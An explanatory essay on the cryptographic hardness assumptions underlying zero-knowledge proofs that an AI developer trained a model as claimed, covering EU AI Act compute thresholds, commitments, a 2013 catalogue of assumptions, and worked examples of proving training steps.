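# Cryptographic assumptions behind zero-knowledge proofs of AI training

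## Training claims and the proofs that could support them

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Blockchain developers were among the first to use it widely, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues recount in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and cryptographers are now adapting it to machine learning. In that setting, the prover is a company that has trained an AI model, the verifier is an auditor or regulator, and the statement is about how the model was trained. The security of these proofs usually depends on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation can solve. If someone found a way to solve them, a company could forge a proof of a training run that never took place.

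### What developers claim

According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), AI rules ask developers to vouch for what data they used, what procedure they followed and how much computation they used.

A claim about data may be positive (the model was trained on this licensed archive) or negative (it was not trained on medical records or on questions from the tests the developer later reports scores on). Claims about procedure cover the training code, settings and random seeds. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes signed records of model development, also lists software library versions and a checksum of the training log. A claim about computation can be a single number, the count of arithmetic operations over the whole run. A developer may instead prefer to certify only the result, for example by showing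 that the finished model reaches a stated score on text the auditor picks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach.

The operation count has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act classes general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" as models "with systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for fractions). Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, as well as provide the technical documentation and public summary of training content required for every general-purpose model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 processors and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

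The figure dates from 2023 and has drawn complaints. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments were urging. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, without reopening the Act itself. Amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but, as the National Law Review noted, left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on that date, still gives 10²⁵ and marks no change to the article. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models by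 requesting information, requesting access to a model, and fining a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover.

The count comes from the developer. Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that demonstrates this. A developer that calculates a figure below the threshold does not have to report it, though the Commission may still designate the model if it learns of it another way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say enforcement relies on self-reporting because no technical means of checking a training run exists. They say the same of the American executive order that set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025.

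### A training run in brief

Training turns data into weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine what the model outputs. The developer starts from initial weights, usually random ones, and repeats one step many times. It takes a small batch of data, measures how badly the current weights predict that batch (the loss), works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (the gradient), and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

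θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, xₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t, xₜ for the batch, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the shift. Working optimisers also carry some memory from step to step, and Liang and colleagues write the loop in a more general form that allows for it. A saved copy of the weights at any point is a checkpoint, and the developer releases the last one, or something built on it. For a model with 405 billion weights a single checkpoint fills about 810 gigabytes. Claims about data concern the batches xₜ. Claims about procedure concern the update rule, its settings and the starting weights, and the operation count is a sum over all the steps.

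### Commitments and hardness assumptions

A *commitment* is a short string that fixes a value, such as a model's weights, without revealing it. The developer would publish one for its dataset before training begins and another for the finished weights, and the auditor would keep both and check every later statement against them. A common construction uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The developer hashes the file m together with a random number r and publishes the result, c = H(m, r). To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and anyone can then recompute c. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a scheme in which the developer publishes a single hash of the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the architecture before the first training step.

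The commitment is *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the value inside. The developer can then post it publicly without anyone, including the auditor, being able to extract the data from it. Hiding depends on the random number. Without it, a rival could guess a file's contents, hash the guess, and compare the result with the commitment. The commitment is *binding* if nobody can open it to two different values. The developer then cannot substitute a cleaner dataset when questioned later, and the auditor knows that the dataset discussed in December is the one committed to in March.

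No commitment of this kind can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the string contains no information about the value, other values must fit it equally well, and only the difficulty of finding one stops the developer from switching to it. The commitment therefore depends on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved belief that no feasible computation solves a given problem. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) mention a case where a solution certainly exists. The hash function SHA-256 has 256-bit outputs, and there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so at least two of those inputs must share an output. Nobody has published such a pair, and nobody has proved that finding one must take long. A developer that builds its commitments on SHA-256 and an auditor who relies on them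 both assume that nobody will find one.

### What the proof adds

Once the developer has made commitments, it can prove that the values inside them satisfy a condition. Cryptographers write this condition as a *relation* between public inputs and a *hidden input*, which the literature calls a witness. For a *proof of training*, the public inputs are the declared procedure and the commitments to the data and the weights. The hidden input consists of the data, the weights and the intermediate results. The relation holds when the procedure, applied to that data, yields those weights.

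*Soundness* means that a prover cannot make the verifier accept a false statement, except with tiny probability. Verifiers usually achieve this by asking random questions. A cheating prover who has a 50% chance of passing each question will pass forty independent ones less than once in a trillion attempts. Soundness prevents obvious tricks by the developer, such as proving something about weights other than the ones it committed to. It gives the auditor reason to believe the claim without relying on the developer's honesty.

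A proof in the strict sense is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers use the term *argument* when soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, although Balan and colleagues, like much of the field, use "zero-knowledge proof" for both. An argument is often shorter and takes less computation to produce. An auditor who relies on an argument has to consider whether the developer, or a state behind it, could gather enough computing power to cheat.

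The claim "some dataset fits this commitment and would produce these weights" could be true even if nobody has such a dataset. Similarly, it is easy to prove that two SHA-256 inputs with the same output exist, but the proof does not show that anyone has them. Designers therefore usually ask for a proof of knowledge, which convinces the verifier that the prover holds the hidden input, in this case a suitable dataset.

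*Zero knowledge* is the property that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. The formal definition requires a simulator, an efficient program that receives the public statement but not the hidden input and still produces records of the conversation that nobody can tell from real ones. Because the auditor could run the simulator alone, the real conversation teaches the auditor nothing about the data beyond the truth of the statement. The developer can therefore answer an audit without revealing anything else about its model, but the auditor can confirm only the exact statement that was proved.

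A *short*, or "succinct", proof has a length and checking time that grow more slowly than the computation it concerns. Producing one can still take the developer a very large amount of computation, but an auditor can check it without a data centre. Shortness and zero knowledge are separate properties, though Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is short. A certificate that a regulator could pass on to others should also work without a live verifier asking questions. The Fiat–Shamir transform makes this possible by using a hash function to generate the questions.

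### Why not open the records, or sign a statement?

Developers could answer many of an auditor's questions by opening their records, but they have reasons to refuse. The weights and the data are commercial secrets, and the data may include personal information. Liang and colleagues add that trained models can memorise and leak sensitive examples, so sharing the weights may also expose some of the data. The AI Act, however, promotes transparency and outside audits, and Balan and colleagues see this conflict as the main motive for cryptographic checks.

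The auditor's work would be hard even with open records. To confirm that a procedure led from a dataset to a set of weights, the auditor would usually have to run it again, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run of Llama 3.1 405B's class. Even a faithful rerun would probably produce slightly different weights, because processors round the numbers they add and the order of the additions varies between runs unless the developer has fixed it. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that the burden of proof belongs on the trainer because reproduction costs too much, though their method relies on behavioural fingerprints of the model and occasional replays of parts of the run.

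A signed statement is far easier to produce than a proof. A digital signature lets anyone confirm who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. In the scheme from *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, the developer also ties its signed claims to the exact bytes of the model, so a customer can check that the claims apply to their copy. Signing has some value because it puts any lie on the record. But the signature verifies even if a claim, such as an operation count, is false. If a developer tells a copyright holder that a certain book was not in the training data, somebody needs access to the data to check, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). A proof tied to a commitment could support that answer without the developer handing over the data. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a frontier training run, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable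 prototype is about three years away.

### The argument from the catalogue

A developer that offered such a proof would be asking the auditor to trust a hardness assumption in place of the developer's word, and in January 2013 a European research network, ECRYPT II, published a list of the assumptions then in use. Vercauteren, Benger and colleagues (2013), in *Final Report on Main Computational Assumptions in Cryptography*, aimed at "an exhaustive overview" of those behind public-key cryptography, the branch in which each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Their catalogue has 128 entries, most of them hard problems and the rest basic tools such as commitments. It suggests an argument about AI training, with three premises, the last of which leans on the other two:

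1. A short certificate of training rests on some hardness assumption.
2. The catalogue lists the assumptions available.
3. So the catalogue fixes what can be certified.

If the argument is right, a regulator could find the limits of certification by checking a list of problems that was closed in 2013. If no problem on the list could support a claim about a training run, the regulator would have to take that claim on trust, however much the developer spent on proving it. Each time someone learned to solve one of the problems, developers would be able to prove fewer claims.

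## The 2013 catalogue of public-key assumptions

Public-key cryptography began with a handful of hardness assumptions. By the time of the ECRYPT II network, which started in 2008, cryptographers were publishing new ones so quickly that one of the network's working groups set up a public wiki to collect them. Vercauteren and colleagues compiled the catalogue from that effort. The catalogue lists 31 contributors, most of them at European universities, and people outside the network could also add to the wiki. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists both the wiki and the report among the network's results.

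The compilers state that each of the 128 entries appears in at least one protocol, but some do not fit that description. A contributor wrote under entry 27, the Linear problem, "Never actually used in cryptography yet it seems". Entry 120 covers the encryption scheme Hidden Field Equations. According to a note there, Aviad Kipnis and Adi Shamir solved the problem behind the scheme's plain version in 1999.

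An entry begins with a precise definition, followed by fields for known reductions to and from other problems, the best known algorithms, uses in cryptography, history, remarks and references. Contributors left many of these fields blank. Entry 19, for instance, has only a definition and one reference, so a reader cannot tell whether the algorithms field is blank because no algorithm was known or because nobody filled it in.

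| Part | Entries | Number | What the part contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic primitives | 1–13 | 13 | General tools, such as functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
| Discrete logarithms | 14–48 | 35 | Finding a hidden exponent, and variants |
| Factoring | 49–77 | 29 | Splitting a large number into primes, and variants |
| Product groups | 78–84 | 7 | Discrete-logarithm problems that involve two groups at once |
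| Pairings | 85–93 | 9 | Problems about maps that combine elements of two groups |
| Lattices | 94–108 | 15 | Finding short or close vectors in a regular grid of points |
| Miscellaneous | 109–128 | 20 | Error-correcting codes, braids, quadratic equations and others |

Discrete logarithms, factoring, product groups and pairings account for 80 of the 128 entries. The basic primitives include commitments (entry 12) and zero knowledge (entry 13).

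### The discrete logarithm problem

Entry 14 is the problem of finding x, given g and h = gˣ. Here g is an element of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them to get a third. The powers of g take r different values before they repeat, where r is prime.

A small example is multiplication of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat, so r is 11. The discrete logarithm of 13 is 7, because 13 is the seventh number in the list. Searching a list of eleven numbers is easy, but the groups that cryptographers use may have around 2²⁵⁶ elements. In groups of that size, computing gˣ from x is still quick, while finding x from gˣ appears to be very slow.

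The best general method in the entry, the parallel Pollard rho algorithm, takes about √r multiplications. For r near 2²⁵⁶ that is about 2¹²⁸, and cryptographers say such a group offers 128 bits of security. Faster methods exist for particular groups, including the one in the example, where the elements are remainders, so designers have to make those groups larger. The entry lists two uses, the digital signature schemes Schnorr and DSA. Its history is a single line that describes the problem as a classical one in number theory, and its only reference is Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*.

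In the field for reductions, a *reduction* from problem A to problem B means a method for solving A quickly with the help of any program that solves B. Cryptographers write this as A ≤ₚ B, where the P stands for polynomial time, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If A ≤ₚ B, then A is no harder than B, apart from that extra work. Entry 14 records that factoring a number N reduces to taking discrete logarithms among remainders modulo N, so anyone who could take those logarithms could also factor N.

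Two problems are equivalent when each reduces to the other, and the catalogue records this for discrete logarithms and entry 25, the *representation problem*. In its two-element version, the problem is to find exponents a and b such that h = g₁ᵃ × g₂ᵇ. This is no easier than finding a discrete logarithm, even though many pairs of exponents give the same h and any of them will do. Suppose someone has a program that solves the representation problem and wants the discrete logarithm of 13 in the example above. They set g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 2³ = 8, and run the program on 13. It might return a = 1 and b = 2, since 2 × 8² = 128, which leaves remainder 13. They know that 8 is 2³, so they can rewrite the answer as a power of 2 with exponent 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, which is the logarithm they wanted. In the other direction, a program for discrete logarithms finds an x with h = g₁ˣ, and the exponents a = x and b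 = 0 solve the representation problem. An auditor who believes that discrete logarithms are hard therefore needs no further assumption to trust a scheme that depends on the representation problem.

Many entries have a reduction in only one direction, usually the less reassuring one. Entry 29, *l-Strong Diffie–Hellman*, reduces to the discrete logarithm problem, so anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can also solve it. The catalogue has no reduction the other way, so somebody might solve it while discrete logarithms stay hard. This has happened with entry 18, a related problem in which the solver receives gᵃ, gᵇ and a third element, and must decide whether the third is g^(ab). According to the catalogue, this can be easy in some groups with pairings, even though finding a or b there may still be hard.

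The catalogue contains far fewer than 128 independent foundations because so many entries reduce to one another. In *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, Barak (2017) sorts the well-studied public-key encryption schemes into two families, an algebraic one that relies on factoring and discrete logarithms and a geometric one that relies on lattices and error-correcting codes. The 80 entries in the middle of the catalogue belong with the algebraic family. A fast algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could run, would undermine nearly all of them.

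### What the list offers to proofs of training, and what it leaves out

The argument from the catalogue requires the list to contain every assumption that a developer could use. It does contain many that matter for proofs of training. Entry 8 is the *random oracle*, an idealised hash function that returns a fresh random output for every new input. According to the catalogue, its main use is the Fiat–Shamir transform. Entry 9 covers *collision-resistant* hash functions, which hash-based commitments need. A collision is two different inputs with the same output.

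In the l-Strong Diffie–Hellman problem, someone chooses a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, g^(a²) and so on up to g^(aˡ). The solver must choose a number w and compute g^(1/(a + w)). The catalogue mentions only one use, a signature scheme, but some *polynomial commitments*, which let a prover show the value of a hidden polynomial at a chosen point, also depend on the problem being hard.

The lattice part includes the *short integer solution* problem, or SIS, as entry 98. Given a random table of numbers A, the solver looks for a list of small whole numbers v, not all zero, such that A × v is 0 modulo q. (The entry omits the "not all zero" condition, without which the problem is trivial.) Multiplying A by a short input, modulo q, gives a hash function. If two different short inputs gave the same output, their difference would solve SIS, so finding a collision is at least as hard as solving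 the problem.

Entry 109, the *knowledge of exponent* assumption, is a claim about programs rather than a problem to solve. Suppose a program receives g and gᵃ and outputs a pair of elements C and Cᵃ. The obvious way to make such a pair is to pick a number c and raise both inputs to it. The assumption is that this is the only way, in the sense that whenever a program produces a pair, a companion program could produce c. Cryptographers use this to argue that a prover must hold the hidden input, though nobody can test such an assumption by setting a public challenge. The only use listed in the entry is an encryption scheme that apparently belongs to the next entry.

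The catalogue has no entry for some other assumptions behind modern proofs. It includes *learning with errors*, or LWE (entry 100), where the task is to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations with small errors, but it omits *Ring-LWE*, a version whose equations follow a regular pattern. Barak explains that the pattern lets n numbers describe a table that would otherwise take n², and that such savings can be crucial in practice. The catalogue also omits *Module-SIS*, a version of SIS whose table holds polynomials instead of plain numbers, although two entries deal with related structured lattices. It has no conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, which represent a polynomial by its values at many points. Many proofs built from hash functions use these codes.

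The catalogue has no entries for some assumptions that predate it. It omits two 2006 proposals, cited by Barak, for cryptography based on *isogenies*, which are structure-preserving maps between elliptic curves. It also omits the approximate common divisor problem, from 2001, in which the solver must recover a secret number from multiples of it with small errors added. *Learning parity with noise*, a relative of LWE that works with single bits, appears only as a remark in LWE's history, though *Assumptions*, a much shorter online list, has an entry for it.

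The entry on hash functions is the most clearly out of date. Its example is SHA-1, with the note that "so far no collision has been found", although attacks had weakened it and SHA-2 and SHA-3 were meant to be safer. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, published a SHA-1 collision in 2017. A developer who had relied on the 2013 entry and committed to a dataset with SHA-1 would have had to replace the commitment. The discrete logarithm entry has also aged. It lists finite fields as a popular choice of group, but Barak reports much faster algorithms for fields of small characteristic.

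The catalogue has a larger gap because it covers public-key cryptography, while much of what a proof of training needs belongs to the older, private-key branch. The basic assumption there is that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that nobody can reverse on a typical input. The catalogue defines them in its first entry but does not survey the candidates. Barak lists what cryptographers know how to build from any one-way function, including commitments, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs for every statement in NP, the class of statements that someone can check quickly when given the right supporting evidence. These proofs need not be short, and making them short may require more than a one-way function.

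Barak describes many assumptions that the catalogue omits, including the security of standard ciphers and hash functions and the hardness of puzzles with no link to public-key cryptography. In one such puzzle, the *planted clique* problem, someone draws a random network of n people in which each pair has an even chance of being acquainted, then secretly picks a group and makes all its members acquainted with one another. The task is to find the group. Nobody knows a fast method once the group is much smaller than √n, and if the problem is as hard as it looks, one-way functions exist. Premise 2 of the argument is therefore false, because the catalogue was incomplete even when it was new.

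### What counts as evidence that a problem is hard

Even a complete list would not show how far an auditor should trust each entry. To address this question, Barak imagines that a mathematician found a fast way to factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in December 1977, four months after *Scientific American* described RSA, the first widely known public-key encryption scheme. Barak thinks that scientists might well have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible, and treated every later proposal as insecure until proven otherwise. Nobody made that discovery, but Barak sees no strong evidence that the two problems are hard, and no good reason to rule out a fast algorithm for ordinary computers.

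Nobody has proved that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. If the two were equal, every function now believed to be one-way could be inverted in polynomial time. As long as the question is open, public-key cryptography has to use unproved assumptions.

The first remaining reason to believe such an assumption is that many capable people have looked for a fast algorithm and not found one. Bill Gasarch gave this as a reason for believing that P and NP differ, in a draft published on the blog Computational Complexity as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), but added that it "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He gave more weight to the theorem that a fast algorithm for one problem, SAT, would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He had no comparable theorem for two narrower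 conjectures, about adding triples of numbers and finding shortest paths, and offered only the failed attempts, the links to a few similar problems, and his own opinion.

Barak makes a similar distinction within cryptography. People have tried and failed to solve both LWE and the hardest problems in NP. But the belief that P and NP differ also gives a coherent theory that fits everything observed so far, and Barak argues that scientists should prefer such a theory for its simplicity. He extends this argument to one-way functions, because reductions show that almost all of cryptography would fail without them. LWE has many consequences, but nobody has shown that public-key encryption requires it, so it could turn out to be easy without contradicting the wider theory.

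Reductions also provide limited support, because a cryptographic key is a random instance of a problem. An ordinary reduction turns an instance of one problem into a specially structured instance of another, so it can show that some instances are hard but gives little evidence about a random one. Factoring, planted clique and LWE therefore have no reductions among them, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Lattice problems are the notable exception. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving random instances of certain lattice problems would also solve the worst instances of others, and the catalogue records a reduction of this kind for SIS. This makes the hardness of SIS more credible than that of a problem whose typical instances might be easy, though the worst-case problem is itself only presumed hard.

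A problem's structure also helps in judging whether it is hard. Many algorithms improve a rough answer step by step, or exploit algebra in which terms cancel, as in systems of linear equations. Designers of hash functions try to block both approaches by mixing operations that are far from linear and making every output bit depend on many input bits. Public-key schemes cannot go as far because they need structure to work, and the structure of factoring and discrete logarithms has already led to algorithms much faster than brute force in many settings. Barak is therefore more suspicious of public-key assumptions than of hash functions. He calls many of these judgements subjective, and he knows of no clean theory of structure that avoids classing some solvable problems as hard.

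### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a widely used hardness assumption that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better: for some constant c above zero, every algorithm would need time 2^(cn). A stronger version concerned conditions with more variables.

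OpenAI announced a refutation of both on 26 October. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the company's algorithm takes time 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic also published a refutation, found by an internal Claude model, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both proofs have versions that a computer can check, and both algorithms count the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

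The new method offers no practical speed-up. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the paper's own settings that the version achieving the stated bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions). The observable universe has an estimated 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow agrees about its practical value, and predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that working SAT solvers already use.

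The result is also limited in theory. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Reaching all of NP would take a far faster algorithm, and P versus NP remains open. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other tasks must be slow. Those arguments have lost their support, but Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. His examples concern networks and lists of vectors, not cryptographic schemes.

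Mallory Knodel addressed the general question for cryptography a month later, after separate results on lattices had set off rumours that AI had broken encryption. She wrote in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026): "Weakening a hardness assumption is not necessarily breaking a standardized cryptographic construction". A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, and Knodel added that even if P equalled NP, the consequences would depend on how efficiently computers could solve the problems.

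The Exponential Time Hypothesis is not in the catalogue, so its refutation removes none of the 128 entries. But each entry, like the hypothesis, records what experts believed and why, not something they had proved. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow named the stronger version of the hypothesis among several assumptions that "we can't be completely confident" about. He added that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, and AI models refuted the hypothesis ten years later.

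## What a proof of training states

According to the argument from the catalogue, the list of assumptions determines what developers can certify. Testing this claim requires stating the exact relation that a proof of training certifies.

### The training relation

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, give the relation for one popular training program. For a program in general, with its settings and random choices written out, it has three conditions:

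c = Com(D, r)

c′ = Com(θ, r′)

θ = Train(D, s, ρ)

D is the dataset and θ is the final weights. Com is the commitment procedure, and r and r′ are the random numbers that make the commitments c and c′ hiding. Train is the training program, s is its settings, and ρ is its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The auditor sees c, c′, s and the program. The hidden input is D, θ, ρ, r and r′. The developer proves that it knows values for all five that meet the three conditions.

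The third condition only makes sense if the same inputs always give the same weights. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), auditors rerun parts of the training instead of checking a proof, and the developer's customer fixes the batch order, optimiser, update rule, randomness and number formats in advance. Even then, the reruns differ slightly between types of processor. Auditors can allow for small differences when they compare a rerun, but the equations in a proof must hold exactly. Most proof systems therefore use *fixed-point* numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and which a computer can handle as whole numbers. Melissaris and colleagues found that using fixed-point numbers changed the accuracy of their models by less than one percentage point.

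The random choices also need rules, because a developer that picks ρ freely could train many models and keep the one it likes best, and every step of that model's training would still be correct. Tan, Gascón and colleagues warn in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) that a developer could bias a model this way. Garg, Goel and colleagues suggest in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) that the auditor could supply the randomness. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues have the developer commit to its data first and then take the order of the examples from a public source of random bits.

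Definitions of soundness also differ. Garg and colleagues assume that the developer committed honestly to some data and random choices, and require that nobody can then get a different model accepted. Melissaris and colleagues require a proof of knowledge, which also protects against a developer that published a meaningless string in place of a commitment and never had a dataset.

### One training step as an equation

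Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y as wx. If w is 2 and the training example has x = 3 and y = 5, the model predicts 6, which is 1 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², its gradient is (wx − y) × x, or 1 × 3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

To get whole numbers, write the weights in tenths, so that the old weight W is 20 and the new weight W′ is 17. Multiplying the update rule by 100 gives

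10W′ = 10W − (Wx − 10y) × x.

The right-hand side is 200 − (60 − 50) × 3 = 170, which equals the left-hand side when W′ is 17. If the developer claims that the new weight is 1.8, W′ is 18 and the left-hand side is 180, so the equation does not hold. In a proof of training, the auditor sees only commitments to these numbers and a proof that the committed numbers satisfy the equation.

The next step brings in rounding. Starting from W = 17 with the same example, the right-hand side is 170 − (51 − 50) × 3 = 167, so the new weight should be 16.7 tenths, which is not a whole number. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues handle this with a second equation. If b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, then

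2a + c = 2c × b + r

for some whole number r that is at least 0 and less than 2c. With a = 167 and c = 10, the left-hand side is 344. The value b = 17 passes, because 344 = 20 × 17 + 4. The value 16 would need r to be 24 and the value 18 would need it to be −16, so both fail.

If weights are recorded in tenths, a change of 0.03 is too small to register, so the model stops learning even though the proof is correct. Finer units solve this but make proving slower. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved a training step on one image, going from units of 1/4,096 to units of 1/32,768 raised the proving time from 48 to 328 seconds. Rounding to the nearest unit instead of always rounding down improved the accuracy of some models by up to 11%.

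Proof systems work with remainders modulo a large prime, so two different numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder. Melissaris and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could exploit this to get a wrong model accepted, by letting intermediate results grow past the prime. To prevent this, their system also proves that every intermediate value stays within a safe range. They say the problem and their solution apply to proofs about machine learning in general.

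An incomplete set of equations is just as dangerous. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) found and fixed a gap in a verifier for linear regression, which had not checked that the error was the prediction minus the correct answer. In the example above, a relation with that gap would accept the weight 1.8, because the developer could give the error as ⅔ instead of 1. The proof would still be sound for the relation as written, so no hardness assumption would protect the auditor.

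A real training step needs very many of these equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory, summed over all layers. The computation fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

### One assumption is enough for every such statement

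Anyone with the hidden input could check the relation by recomputing the commitments and running the training again. This takes about as long as the original run, which is polynomial time, so the statement that a suitable hidden input exists is in NP.

Barak notes that any one-way function is enough to build zero-knowledge proofs for all NP statements. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 how to make these proofs from commitments. Their method uses the puzzle of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A standard method turns any NP statement into a network that has such a colouring exactly when the statement is true, and a prover who knows the hidden input can work out the colouring.

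The two parties then repeat the following round:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of each point.
2. The verifier picks one line.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two points that the line joins.
4. The verifier checks that the colours differ.

The verifier learns nothing from a round, because it sees only two different colours in a random arrangement. If the statement is false, every colouring has at least one line with matching ends. In a network with 100 lines, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking such a line each round, so a cheating prover would pass 2,800 rounds less than once in a trillion attempts.

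The third premise of the argument is false, because a developer with one secure one-way function can prove any claim about a training run that anyone with the hidden input could check efficiently. Such claims include "no record in D matches this book", "the steps add up to fewer than 10²⁵ operations" and "the model answers 80% of these questions correctly". Even if somebody solved all 80 of the catalogue's problems about discrete logarithms, factoring, product groups and pairings, developers could still prove them all, as long as some one-way function remained secure.

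Nobody would use the method on a real training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations would give a network with more than 10²⁵ lines, and the prover would have to make more than 10⁵⁰ commitments. The proof would also be far longer than the record of the training. Garg and colleagues describe a similar gap between theory and practice for more modern general-purpose systems, where producing a very short proof takes at least a thousand times as long as the training, and some faster systems produce proofs as large as the whole computation. A defender of the argument could therefore still say that the choice of assumption limits which claims have a *short* proof.

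The cryptographic assumption affects the size of a proof and the time needed to produce and check it. Xia and colleagues proved the same statement about one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, using different commitment schemes. They kept the proof system the same and changed only the commitment scheme and the number system that went with it. With commitments based on elliptic curves, whose security depends on discrete logarithms or related problems, the proof took up about 0.9 megabytes. The developer needed about 14 seconds to produce it and the auditor about 6 seconds to check it. With commitments based on hash functions, the proof grew to 6.6 megabytes, but proving took 9 seconds and checking 2.4. They caution that the difference in number systems may explain part of the result.

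Some schemes also need a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret and then destroys the secret. ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can run on KZG, a pairing-based scheme that needs a trusted setup, or on another scheme that does not. The setup it uses had more than 75 participants and is secure if at least one of them was honest.

The choice also affects the strength of the guarantee. With suitable commitments, the colouring proof is a proof in the strict sense, meaning it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Short proofs are generally only arguments, which are sound against provers with limited computing power, and some would fail against a quantum computer.

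ZKBoost separates the statement being proved from the choice of proof system. Melissaris and colleagues first wrote a list of checks that works with any general-purpose proof system based on addition and multiplication. They then chose one that is fast for the developer but requires the auditor to take part in a live exchange.

### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues built a proof that covers the whole training procedure for *logistic regression*, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of a record's features and turns it into a probability. Lenders can use such a model to decide on loan applications. They tested the proof on a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each.

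In the proof by Garg and colleagues, the developer splits the secret data among imaginary parties, simulates them training the model together, and commits to what each party would have seen. The auditor picks some of the parties at random and checks their part of the work. A few parties' views reveal nothing about the data, but the auditor would very probably catch a developer that cheated. The researchers made the proof smaller by replacing much of what the auditor would have to read with short proofs, which use a commitment scheme built from hash functions. They also replaced the model's smooth S-shaped curve with three straight lines.

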